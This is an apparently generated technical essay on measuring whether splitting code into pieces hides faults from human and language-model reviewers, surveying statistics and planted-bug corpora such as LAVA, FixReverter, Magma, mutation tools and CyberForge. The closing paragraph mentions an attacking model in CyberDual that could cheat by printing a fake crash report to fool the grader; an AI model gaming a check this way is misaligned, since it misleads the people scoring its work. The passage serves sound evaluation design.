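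The experimenter should fix all the splitting tool's settings and run it before anyone looks up where the faults are. For each fault, reviewers need to read only the pieces that contain any part of it, mixed with a random sample of clean pieces to measure false alarms. If the tool splits a fault across several pieces, the experimenter should count that as a result and not repair it by hand.

Oracle pieces are still useful as an extra condition. If a model finds a fault in the oracle piece but misses it under the scheme, the scheme probably caused the miss. If it misses the fault in both, a better scheme probably won't help. Oracle pieces also reveal losses that a comparison with whole files can't, because whole-file review already splits a fault that spans two files.

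### A worked comparison

In an invented experiment, reviewers look for 200 planted faults in whole files and again in smaller pieces cut from those files:

| | Found in pieces | Missed in pieces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found in whole files** | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| **Missed in whole files** | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| **Total** | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The detection rate is 65% for whole files and 62% for pieces. To see whether chance could explain the difference, one can use the *McNemar test*, which ignores the 166 faults with the same result both times and looks at the other 34. If splitting made no difference, each of the 34 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a tossed coin. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of every result at least as uneven as 20 to 14:

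*p* = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 14)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.39

Here C(34, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* faults out of 34. A difference this large would occur by chance in about 39% of experiments, so the loss is not statistically significant.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated that the exact test is conservative, giving false positives barely 3% of the time when it is meant to give them 5% of the time, even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact *p*-value. In this example that gives 0.31, which doesn't change the conclusion.

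It would be wrong to conclude that splitting preserves detection. The standard error of the difference is √(34 − 6²/200) / 200, or about 2.9 points, where 6 is the gap between 20 and 14. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 2.7. The data are compatible with a serious loss. (Without pairing they would tell us even less, since the interval would stretch from −12.4 to +6.4. Pairing helps because the same faults tend to be hard under both schemes.)

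Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a gentler treatment works nearly as well as the standard one. Before the trial, they fix a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they would accept. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) explains that the new treatment passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin, and that the absence of a significant difference isn't enough. With a tolerated loss of 5 points, the invented scheme fails because its interval extends to −8.7. The experiment hasn't shown that splitting lowers detection or that it preserves it.

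Testing more faults would answer the question, but it might take many more. If the schemes had equal detection rates and disagreed on 17% of faults, as they did here, about 530 faults would give an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss. If splitting lowered detection by 3 points, the same chance of ruling out a 5-point loss would require about 3,300 faults.

An overall margin can also be too wide. Cuzick and Sasieni describe a trial of radiotherapy during breast cancer surgery that met its margin of 2.5 percentage points even though 24 patients had local recurrences, against 11 under the standard treatment. Recurrences were rare, so more than doubling them raised the overall rate only slightly. Similarly, if spanning faults made up a tenth of the sample and splitting hid half of them, overall detection would fall by only 5 points.

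The experimenter should therefore decide in advance to report spanning faults separately. Let 40 of the 200 invented faults have their parts in different pieces of one file, while the other 160 each fit in one piece:

| Faults | Found both ways | Whole files only | Pieces only | Neither way | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between pieces (40) | 12 | 12 | 2 | 14 | −25 points (−41.6 to −8.4) |
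| Within one piece (160) | 98 | 8 | 12 | 42 | +2.5 points (−3.0 to +8.0) |

In the same 200 results, the interval for faults within one piece stays above −5, so the experiment shows that splitting preserves detection of them. For faults split across pieces, it shows a loss well beyond the margin (exact McNemar test, *p* ≈ 0.013).

Careless procedure is especially risky in this test because it tends to make the two conditions look alike. If reviewers who are given pieces open other files when they get stuck, or if the scoring accepts flags that are right by chance, the difference shrinks and a scheme that lowers detection may pass.

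### Faults that share a project

All the calculations above treat the 200 faults as independent. But an experimenter might plant 20 faults in each of ten projects, and a scheme that works well on a project will work well for many of the faults in it. Miller shows how to correct the standard error for such groups. In one reading test for language models, grouping the questions about the same passage tripled the standard error.

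When groups are of equal size *m* and results within a group have correlation *r*, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With 20 faults per project and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, and the interval for the invented experiment widens to between −12.7 and +6.7 points. Even this interval is optimistic, because ten projects are too few to estimate the correlation well. Another method is to draw whole projects at random, with replacement, thousands of times and see how much the difference varies. With either method, 200 faults in 50 projects give much more information than 200 faults in ten. Repeated runs on the same bug also form a group, so Heelan's 100 runs per input give a good deal of evidence about one bug but very little about bugs in general.

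Finally, testing several schemes makes a false positive more likely. Four schemes make six pairs, and if the tests were independent and no schemes really differed, the chance of at least one result looking significant at the 5% level would be about one in four. Lira and colleagues used Holm's correction, which *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also provides. With six comparisons, the correction requires the smallest *p* to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails.

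## Bugs inserted by automatic tools such as LAVA

Ruling out a 5-point loss in the hypothetical experiment would take at least about 530 faults, more than most experimenters could insert by hand. LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), which Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built in 2016, can insert thousands. But they designed it to test tools that run programs, and its bugs are much less suitable for testing human and model reviewers.

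### How LAVA plants a bug

LAVA first runs a C program on an ordinary input file under *taint tracking*. An emulator gives each byte of the input its own label and follows the labels as the program copies the bytes and computes with them. The labels show which variables depend on which parts of the file at any point in the run.

LAVA then looks for input bytes that the program has read but hardly used. *Liveness* counts the branches that a byte has helped to decide, and the *taint compute number* counts the calculation steps between the input and a variable. If both are low, an attacker can set the variable to any value without changing the program's path. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues call such values DUAs, for "dead, uncomplicated and available". For example, when they ran `file`, which identifies file types, on another program, it ignored the bytes that locate a certain table. The bytes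 that identify the processor decided many branches, because `file` has to report the processor.

Next LAVA picks an *attack point*, which is a place later in the same run where a stray value could corrupt memory. In the 2016 version this was always an argument in a function call. Finally LAVA adds code that carries the DUA to the attack point and uses it there. If the variable is still in scope, one edit is enough. Otherwise LAVA saves the value in a static variable, which keeps its contents between function calls, and fetches it later. In `file`, one bug had its source in `encodings.c` and its effect in `readcdf.c`. Slightly shortened, the additions were:

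```c
/* encodings.c: save four bytes of the input */
lava_set(lava);

/* readcdf.c: use them */
cdf_read_header((&info) + lava_get()
    * (0x6c617661 == lava_get()), &h)
```

The comparison gives 1 if the saved value equals the constant and 0 otherwise. Normally the code adds zero to the pointer `&info`, which leaves it unchanged. If the four bytes spell "lava", the constant's value in character codes, the pointer moves far outside its proper memory.

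LAVA then recompiles the program, writes the trigger into the input file and checks that the program crashes. Every bug that passes comes with a PoC. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, using one input file per program:

| Program | Lines of C | Seconds per attempt | Successful attempts | Minutes per working bug | Source files involved in candidate bugs |
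|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 10,809 | 16 | 38.7% | 0.7 | 11 of 19 |
| `readelf` | 21,052 | 354 | 53.2% | 11 | 2 of 12 |
| `bash` | 98,871 | 153 | 9.6% | 27 | 44 of 143 |
| `tshark` | 2,186,252 | 542 | 17.7% | 51 | 122 of 1,272 |

The minutes per working bug follow from the previous two columns. At those speeds, one computer could plant 530 bugs in about six hours in `file` and about 19 days in `tshark`. LAVA can plant bugs only in code that its input file causes the program to run, so every candidate in `readelf` lay in the same two source files (last column).

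### The distance between source and effect

For each bug, LAVA records the file and line of both the source and the attack point. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues could easily have counted how many pairs crossed from one function or file to another, but they don't report this. They measured distance in executed instructions because they wanted to know how much of the run LAVA left in its natural state. They divided the number of instructions executed before the program reaches the source by the number executed before it reaches the attack point. For a large share of the bugs, the ratio was close to 1, which they take as a sign of realism.

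This ratio doesn't measure how many files a bug spans. If the source comes after 50 million instructions and the attack point after 55 million, the ratio is 0.91 although five million instructions lie between them. Even a source and attack point only a few instructions apart can be in different files, since a single function call can take the program into another file. An experimenter who wanted LAVA bugs that cross files would have to select them from the recorded locations.

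### What the first two tools found

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested two tools, which they did not name. One was a *fuzzer*, which runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new code. The other used *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that would make the program follow a chosen path.

The first corpus, LAVA-1, had 69 bugs in `file`, each in its own copy of the program. Some needed one exact four-byte value, others accepted any value in a range, and ten used one part of the value as a trigger and another to set the size of the overflow. The fuzzer and the symbolic tool each got five hours per bug. The fuzzer found 23 bugs and the symbolic tool found 6, calculated from the reported percentages. Twenty of the fuzzer's bugs came from the two widest ranges, which random changes hit easily. It found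 none of the 12 bugs that needed an exact value.

The second corpus, LAVA-M, put many exact-value bugs at once into four small Unix utilities:

| Program | Found by either tool | Found by the symbolic tool | Found by the fuzzer | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `who` | 18 | 18 | 0 | 2,136 |
| `md5sum` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 57 |
| `base64` | 14 | 9 | 7 | 44 |
| `uniq` | 7 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| All four | 41 | 27 | 16 | 2,265 |

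Together the tools found 1.8% of the bugs, but `who` accounts for 94% of the corpus. In the other three programs, they found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%. Many of the bugs in `who` also shared an attack point, and the symbolic tool could find only one bug at each. The 2,136 bugs in `who` are therefore not independent tests, and an experimenter who used them would have to correct for grouping.

The study did not measure false alarms. LAVA also created some bugs by accident, because the code that saves a value may read through an invalid pointer. The tools found some of these bugs, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had to remove them and run the tests again. In a review experiment, correct reports of such bugs could be mistaken for false alarms.

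### Synthetic and organic bugs

LAVA-M soon became a standard test, and toolmakers learned to score well on it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that its bugs followed a simple pattern and might not resemble naturally occurring ones. *SAVIOR* (2019) reported that the fuzzers it tested reached the code containing the bugs almost at once and then only had to match a 32-bit constant.

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) is the largest check on whether such bugs stand in for real ones. Three of the researchers, Dolan-Gavitt, Robertson and Leek, had helped create LAVA. The team ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets for a total of 83.5 years of processor time. Four targets were the LAVA-M programs, and 16 came from Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding competition that mostly used newer versions of LAVA.

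One of their experiments shows that recognisable constants can make inserted bugs much easier to find. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs on its own, and 655 when given a list of the constants that appear in the compiled program. The list contained most of the values needed to trigger the bugs, so AFL found more of them without any better analysis of the program.

The newer versions of LAVA were meant to prevent this by giving some bugs a trigger that combined three values from the input, such as *xy* − *z* = *C*, where *C* is a constant. Fuzzers with equation solvers got around it by setting *y* to 1 and *z* to 0, which leaves *x* = *C*, the same test as before. The harder Rode0day bugs took a median of about three hours to find, compared with one minute for the easy ones in LAVA-M, but three hours is still well within an ordinary fuzzing run.

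The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported *organic* bugs, which programmers had made by accident. The fuzzers found none of them, though the experiment's setup made many of them hard to find. Most don't reliably crash a program unless it is compiled with a memory checker, which Bundt and colleagues left out because LAVA's bugs don't need one. Another 17 were in `tcpdump`, a network tool, and could occur only with command-line options that the experiment didn't use. In a later experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known organic bugs in `file`.

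Bundt and colleagues have stronger evidence about location. They defined a program's main path as the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known organic bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs lay on this path or one step away from it. A fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions off the path to reach either of two organic bugs they examined in `file`. The difference arises because LAVA can plant bugs only along a run it has already recorded.

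This tells us less about reviewers than about fuzzers. A reviewer can open any function without first finding an input that reaches it, so a bug far from the main path isn't necessarily hard to read, and the reviewer may not need to read the whole route to recognise it. The study does show that bugs in a corpus can rank as hard or easy for reasons that have little to do with real bugs, but no comparable study of LAVA bugs has settled what those reasons would be for human or model reviewers.

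### Removing real checks

LAVA adds dangerous code. *EvilCoder* (2020) describes the alternative, which is to make existing safe code vulnerable. Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (*FixReverter*, 2022) automated a version of this on a large scale. They studied 814 published vulnerabilities and found that 170 had been repaired by adding a condition that stops the program, skips some code or corrects a value. Their tool looks for similar conditions in other code and removes them.

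Before it removes one, it checks that the program can reach the condition and that the value being tested later flows into a pointer read or write, following the value from one function to another. In one example from a Binutils program, the function `find_link` contained these lines:

```c
if (oheader == NULL)
    continue;
if (section_match(oheader, iheader))
    return i;
```

FixReverter disables the first test, so the program can pass a NULL pointer to `section_match`, which reads through it and crashes. The result resembles the libgit2 fault. A reviewer of `find_link` sees it pass a pointer to another function, while a reviewer of `section_match` sees a function that relies on its callers to supply a valid one. Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*, describe FixReverter's patterns as "single-location-only".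 The edit is in a single location, but the fault can still span two functions.

Zhang and colleagues planted 7,910 such bugs in ten programs and ran five fuzzers on them. The fuzzers reached 24% of the altered conditions and produced the dangerous value at 8%. Only 219 bugs, under 3%, crashed a program on their own, while others caused a crash only in combination. Some of the rest may be real bugs that no fuzzer triggered, and some may be harmless because another check catches the bad value. A review experiment therefore can't use all 7,910. Using only the 219 would avoid the harmless edits but restrict the sample to bugs that fuzzers can find in a day.

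The published counts are by program and pattern, so they don't show how many of the 219 span more than one function or file. But the tool records where each tested value comes from and where the program uses it, so an experimenter could count these before choosing a sample.

### Putting real bugs back

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) used only real bugs in *Magma*. They took 118 from the histories of seven widely used programs and put them back into newer versions by hand, a process they call forward-porting. Automating this would have been difficult, partly because 34% of the repairs covered more than one "scope", meaning a block of code, a function or a module. That percentage is a rare measurement of how far real security repairs spread, but it is not the share of spanning faults, because two blocks in one function count as two scopes and a spanning fault may need only a one-line repair.

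Real bugs need maintenance as the surrounding code changes. Riom and colleagues took 32 of Magma's bugs for which they could find a public proof of concept (PoC). For 17, undoing the original fix was enough to make the PoC work in the latest version. For nine more, they also had to undo later changes, and they gave up on the other six. More than half of the interfering changes concerned how the program checked or processed its input.

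Researchers still use Magma. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 papers from 2025 that used it, all on fuzzing, including one that used fuzzing to look for backdoors. Magma's 2025 version has 127 bugs in nine programs. In 24-hour trials, three fuzzers reached 77 of them and triggered 43.

As with the libgit2 fault, a language model may have memorized Magma's bugs during training. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that scores on well-known benchmarks can't reliably measure how a model reasons about vulnerabilities, because models may have been trained on the tests and the tests contain telltale structures.

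### What a reader would notice

All three tools leave such structures in the source code:

| Tool | Visible traces | Can an experimenter remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| LAVA | Calls to `lava_set` and `lava_get`; a pointer shifted by the result of a comparison with an odd constant | The names, yes; the strange arithmetic is the bug itself |
| FixReverter | Conditions replaced by `if (0)`; numbered switches; messages such as "trigger bug index 529" | Yes, by deleting the disabled statement and the logging code |
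| Magma | A call to `magma_log`, just before the faulty line, that states the condition for triggering the bug | Yes, by deleting the call |

A fuzzer doesn't read source code, so most of these traces don't affect it. Hazimeh and colleagues wrote Magma's logging calls to avoid adding branches that a fuzzer could detect. But a call that contains the condition under which the next line will fail almost reveals the bug to a person or language model reading the code.

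LAVA's traces cause the most trouble for an experiment on splitting code. In the `file` example, the source is in `encodings.c` and the effect is in `readcdf.c`, but a reviewer who sees only `readcdf.c` can tell that something is badly wrong, because ordinary code doesn't move a pointer when a stored number happens to equal a constant. The bug therefore isn't a spanning fault by the definition used here, although it looks like one.

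If traces visible in every version of the code reveal a share *t* of the faults, independently of whether the reviewer understands the faults, the measured difference in detection between whole code and pieces is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *t*. Suppose reviewers would find 60% of the faults in whole code and 20% in pieces without the traces, and the traces reveal 90%. Detection rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 96% in whole code and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 92% in pieces. The measured loss is then 4 points instead of 40, and the splitting scheme would pass a test that allows a loss of up to 5 points.

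Renaming LAVA's functions and varying its constants would lower *t*, but probably not to zero. A newer mode of LAVA passes the saved values from function to function instead of storing them globally, but those functions must then carry an array unrelated to their work, which is another sign of insertion. Bundt and colleagues also note that LAVA works on C source after preprocessing, which normally removes comments and expands abbreviations. Reviewers of whole files would then lose clues like the comment in libgit2's parser, which could also make whole-file review look no better than reviewing slices.

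An experimenter can estimate how much reviewers rely on traces left by the insertion tool by including decoys, which are pieces with the same kinds of names, constants and disabled statements but no bug. If reviewers flag the decoys about as often as the pieces with planted bugs, they are responding to the traces.

FixReverter is the most promising of the three for this purpose, provided its traces are removed. It can plant new bugs in code that a model hasn't seen in altered form, and a missing check looks like something a programmer might have forgotten. But it plants only bugs that crash a program, because a fuzzer needs a visible failure. This excludes bugs such as an online shop accepting an expired login, since the shop keeps running normally. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues likewise doubted that LAVA's method would ever produce logic errors, so neither tool can be used to test whether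 a splitting scheme hides such errors.

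## Mutation and faults at module interfaces

*Mutation* is an older method than those of LAVA and FixReverter, and it can plant the logic errors that they can't. A tool takes working code, makes one small change according to a fixed rule, and saves the result as a separate copy. The copy is a *mutant* and the rule is a *mutation operator*. Here are four common operators, applied to the cash machine program that charges a fee of 2 on withdrawals above 100:

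| Operator | Original line | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a comparison | `if amount > 100:` | `if amount >= 100:` |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `balance = balance - amount - fee` | `balance = balance - amount + fee` |
| Replace a constant | `fee = 2` | `fee = 0` |
| Delete a statement | `count = count + 1` | (line removed) |

Programmers normally use mutants to judge their tests. They run the tests on every mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result than it does on the original program. The share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*. In a review experiment, people or models read the mutants instead, and the experimenter counts how many they detect.

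Some mutants aren't faulty. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, describes a program that collects characters in a buffer and stops with an error if `pos >= BUFLEN-2`. Changing `>=` to `==` makes no difference, because `pos` rises by one at a time and can't jump past the limit. No algorithm can identify every such *equivalent mutant*, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they make up 5% to 20% of all mutants. A reviewer who accepts one is right but would be marked as having missed a bug. An experimenter can avoid this by using only mutants that at least one test kills, and that test then serves as a PoC.

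The original code may also contain faults. One of the textbook's authors used the buffer program regularly and believed it was correct, but the authors found a real fault in it while working through its mutants for the chapter.

### Whether mutants can stand in for real faults

Real faults are often more complicated than a changed operator. The usual defence of mutation is the *coupling effect*, the hypothesis that tests which uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones too. Demillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978).

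Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 357 real faults from five Java programs with 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added one test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if the larger set also killed more mutants, which happened for 73% of the faults. Part of the effect came from running more code, since the added test killed more mutants in only 59% of cases when it ran no new statements.

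The other 95 faults are more interesting for the study of splitting. In 31 of them, the code called the wrong function, passed the wrong arguments, left out a call, or broke some other rule for using code elsewhere. One was in Joda-Time, a Java library for dates:

```java
new Partial(iChronology, newTypes, newValues)  // faulty
new Partial(newTypes, newValues, iChronology)  // repaired
```

Nobody can tell from these lines alone which order is right. In another case, a charting program read a field that might be null instead of calling a method that checked for null first. Just and colleagues found that the ordinary operators could not imitate this fault, because the check was intact but the program didn't use it. Common mutants therefore seem to represent spanning faults worse than they represent faults in general.

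All this evidence concerns tests, not reviewers. A test runs the whole program, however its code is split. A test that fails because of a wrong comparison may well also fail because of a deeper fault in the same calculation, but a reviewer who notices the wrong comparison may still miss a fault that is partly in a file they haven't seen.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared how often language models miss real bugs and mutants in code review. Twelve models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog, 42 of which came in one version with a real bug and another with a mutant. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions, so a general tendency to reject designs doesn't explain the gap. Most of the "real" bugs were mistakes that other language models had made when writing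 the designs. Mahmud suggests that these are harder to see because the surrounding code was also generated to look right, whereas a mutant changes one visible symbol. The models always saw a complete module and its specification, so the experiment didn't test splitting, but it suggests that detection rates for mutants overestimate detection of real bugs.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults can also help to estimate how many natural faults reviewers have missed. This method, *error seeding*, usually goes under the name of the software engineer Harlan Mills. Suppose an experimenter plants 20 faults, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 natural faults. They found 75% of the planted faults. If they also found 75% of the natural ones, the program had 30 / 0.75 = 40 natural faults, of which 10 remain. In general,

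natural faults ≈ natural faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found)

With only 20 planted faults, the estimate is rough. If 15 of them are detected, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 51% to 91%, so the estimated number of natural faults ranges from 33 to 59.

A larger problem is the assumption that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task. The experimenters made 408 faulty versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. Planted and natural errors were roughly alike overall, and both ranged from easy to very hard to find. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one. Andrews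 (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect, which would make the estimate too high. Both results again come from running programs.

Spanning faults can also break the assumption in the other direction. Suppose each of the 20 planted faults fits in one file, and the program has 60 natural faults, 20 of which span files. Reviewers who read one file at a time find 75% of the faults that fit in a file and none of the rest. They report 15 planted faults and 30 natural ones, as before, so the estimate is still 40 and leaves out the 20 spanning faults. Planting more single-file faults would narrow the interval around 40 without bringing the estimate closer to 60.

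### Mutating the connections between modules

*Interface mutation*, which Delamaro, Maldonado and Mathur set out in *Interface Mutation* (2001), changes only the code through which modules exchange data. In their work on C programs, a module is a function. When one function calls another, data can cross in four ways: as a value passed in, through a pointer that both functions can use, through a global variable, or as a return value. An earlier report on the method, *Interface Mutation Test Adequacy Criterion* (Delamaro, Maldonado and colleagues, 1998), lists operators for all four. Some change the call and others change the function that receives it. These invented lines illustrate five of them:

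| Place | Operator | Original line | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call | Switch two arguments | `refund(customer, order);` | `refund(order, customer);` |
| The call | Add or subtract one | `send(buf, len);` | `send(buf, len + 1);` |
| The call | Delete the call | `lock(account);` | (line removed) |
| The called function | Replace a return statement | `return ERROR;` | `return 0;` |
| The called function | Increment a shared variable | `if (attempts > 3)` | `if (++attempts > 3)` |

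The method aims to imitate faults in which a wrong value crosses the connection between functions. A wrong value passed to the called function may cause a failure there, or it may lead to a wrong result that causes a failure after the function returns. A function may also receive correct values and return wrong ones, as libgit2's parser did with empty packets. Replacing the repaired parser's error return with `return 0` would recreate much the same fault. If a function receives correct values and itself prints a wrong result, no wrong value has crossed the connection, so the method leaves such faults to ordinary tests of single functions.

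Delamaro and colleagues test one connection at a time, so a change inside a called function takes effect only when the call comes from the chosen place. The program must check where the call came from as it runs. In a review experiment, that check could show reviewers that the bug was planted. An experimenter would have to remove it and accept that the mutant changes the function for all its callers.

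They tried the method on SPACE, a program of about 4,500 lines that the European Space Agency used to describe arrays of antennas. Its developers had recorded 33 faults. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters reinserted some of the faults that fewer than 10% of random tests would reveal, for a total of 159 reinsertions. They then ran through 2,000 random tests and kept each one that killed an interface mutant no earlier test had killed. The kept tests revealed 155 of the 159 reinserted faults. Tests selected using only mutants of calls, of which there were at most 447, revealed 142.

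This result is impressive for testing but of little use for judging review. The experiment did not compare these tests with tests chosen by ordinary mutants or at random. The developers had also classed only 3 of the 33 faults as mismatches between modules, so the tests mostly found faults of other kinds.

### One changed line, two modules to read

Interface mutants are useful for a review experiment because of how much code a reader needs to detect them. For example, the switched arguments in `refund(order, customer)` might both be plain identification numbers. The call is in `orders.c`, and the function, which expects the customer first, is in `pay.c`. Either file makes sense by itself. The experimenter changed one line, but a reviewer needs both files to know that it is wrong, so this is a spanning fault.

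Reviewers can usually spot an ordinary mutant by seeing less of the code. In the cash machine program, `balance - amount + fee` adds the fee to the customer's money, which looks wrong in any piece that contains the line. Changing `> 100` to `>= 100` is harder to spot because the reviewer doesn't know the bank's rule about fees, and seeing more code might not reveal it.

The experimenter has to check for each mutant whether one part of the code is enough to recognise it, because the type of operator doesn't determine this. A reviewer may question `len + 1` without seeing the function that receives it, and another call to `refund` in the same file could reveal the right order. Conversely, the ordinary operator that deletes statements sometimes deletes a call that another module depends on.

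Without this check, a corpus of ordinary mutants can make almost any way of splitting code look harmless. Suppose splitting lowers detection of faults that span pieces from 60% to 20% and doesn't affect detection of other faults. Overall detection then falls by less than 5 percentage points if fewer than one in eight faults in the corpus span pieces. Adding thousands more mutants of the same kind would only make this misleading result more convincing.

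Such corpora are still easy to find. *PITMuS* (2026) describes a tool that turns Java mutants into collections of bugs for research, where each bug changes one statement in one file. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) used 60,780 mutants of three Python projects, made with standard operators such as replacing constants and comparisons. These mutants are reasonable for studying tests, but reusing them to study splitting would probably yield very few spanning faults.

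### Mutants written by language models

Fixed rules are poor at producing realistic faults, and since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models to write mutants instead. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) was the first report of a company doing this at scale.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, point out that existing generators show the model only the function it will change, which hides how that function depends on the rest of the program. Their tool, SMART, divides the function into even smaller chunks, but it also gives the model similar bugs from a library of 130,000 real ones. They tested it on 1,991 real Java bugs by checking whether the tests that expose a bug also detect the mutants. SMART scored 92.6%, against 57.9% for an earlier generator, LLMut. In one example, it changed `dataset.getRowCount()`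 to `dataset.getColumnCount()` in code that counts the series in a chart. Just and colleagues found that ordinary operators could not produce this kind of fault, a call to a similar but wrong function. A reviewer may need to look up whether the dataset keeps its series in rows or columns to be sure the call is wrong. Models can thus produce some spanning faults without seeing the other module, but SMART's library contains only bugs repaired within one continuous block of code, so it offers no examples of faults that need edits in several places.

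Kiele and colleagues gave models a function and its tests and asked for a bug that the tests would miss. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 87.7% of the mutants passed the original tests but failed a much larger hidden set. The figure was 12.2% when the models didn't see the tests and 4.4% for mutmut, a tool that follows fixed rules. Such bugs are useful for review experiments because the faults that reach a reviewer have often passed the project's tests. However, all the programs were small single functions, and a bug that tests miss may still be obvious to a reader.

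The closest modern relative of interface mutation comes from Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*. They observe that general mutation tools don't specifically target the way a function uses other components, and had the model DeepSeek-v4-pro apply five operators that do:

- Repeat a call: `authorize()` becomes `authorize(); authorize()`.
- Change an argument: `cache.get(key)` becomes `cache.get("MUTATED")`.
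- Remove a call, such as `audit.record(id)`.
- Insert a call that should not be there, such as `dao.delete(id)`.
- Swap two calls: `authorize(); settle()` becomes `settle(); authorize()`.

They kept only mutants that passed every check on the function's results but failed a check on how it called other components. These mutants return the right answer while doing something wrong along the way. Some would suit a test of splitting, such as a repeated `authorize()`, which may be harmless or may reserve the customer's money twice, depending on code in the payment component. A mutant that settles a payment before authorising it would not be suitable, because the names alone suggest the mistake. An experimenter would also have to replace `"MUTATED"` with a believable key, because any reviewer would notice it in any piece.

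## Bugs and backdoors written by models, and faults that span files

The mutants that models wrote for Kiele and colleagues were all in small, single functions. Other researchers now have models plant security faults in complete projects, then run the altered program to prove that each fault is real. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a large corpus of 1,034 such faults in 80 C and C++ projects.

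### How CyberForge plants a vulnerability

CyberForge takes its projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, because each comes with instructions for building it automatically. It keeps only projects whose tests all pass in five separate runs, which leaves 100. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, then inserts faults using two pipelines.

The fuzzer-guided pipeline inserts faults into code that a fuzzer can already reach. OSS-Fuzz projects include *harnesses*, small programs that pass the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. CyberForge lists the functions that the harnesses reach and ranks them by how dangerous a fault there would be and how easily an input could trigger it. The model receives one location and weakens an existing safety check with a small edit to a single file. If the altered program compiles and passes its tests, the model writes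 a PoC, and a fuzzer also searches for an input that triggers the fault.

The agentic pipeline also covers code that harnesses don't reach. It picks locations by matching the project's functions against known vulnerable ones in PrimeVul, or by having several agents (models that can search files and run tools) each look for places to insert one family of weakness. After the edit, an agent traces data backwards from the altered line to check that input from outside the program can reach it. Another agent builds the PoC. If its attempts keep failing, the pipeline makes a new edit.

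Both pipelines end with the same check. The original and altered programs must pass all the project's tests, and the PoC must trigger the fault only in the altered program. Passing the tests shows that the edit preserves the normal behaviour they cover. The PoC results show that the edit caused the failure, since a bug already in the original would have appeared in both versions.

One of the faults is in Guetzli, Google's program for compressing JPEG images. A JPEG file contains segments that each begin with their length. Guetzli checked that the file held that many bytes before copying them, and CyberForge deleted the check. The PoC is a 504-byte file with a segment whose length is given as 65,535 bytes, so the program reads far beyond the end of the data. The project's tests still pass because the lengths in normal images are correct.

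Proving a fault is much harder than writing one. CyberForge made 16,172 attempts, of which 6.4% passed. When Lbath and colleagues reduced the agentic pipeline to a single pass, 68% of its edits compiled and passed the tests, but none passed the final check. Accepting every edit that compiled would therefore fill the answer key with unproven faults. Some of the rejected edits may have been real vulnerabilities for which the model couldn't find the right input. The corpus is therefore skewed towards faults that Gemma could trigger, and it probably contains too few that require understanding several files.

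Most of CyberForge's faults are memory errors, as with LAVA and FixReverter. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted a wider range of faults, including faulty access control and login checks, in 250 tasks that cover 185 types of weakness and eight languages. They wrote exploits and functionality tests for every task, and accepted a task only if the vulnerable version failed these checks and a reference repair passed them. These exploits don't need to cause a crash, so the method would work for a fault such as the online shop accepting an expired login. The agents receive the whole repository and a description of the likely threats, but not the type, location or number of the faults. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, repaired 67% of the faults on a single attempt. The benchmark leaves out deliberately malicious code, so it has no backdoors.

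Proving that a planted fault is real takes extra care when the model that planted it has a reason to cheat. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest between attacking and reviewing models, in which an attacker could make the program print a fake crash report. The grader therefore ignores the program's output and relies on the operating system's record of how the program ended, together with a memory checker's report sent through a separate channel.

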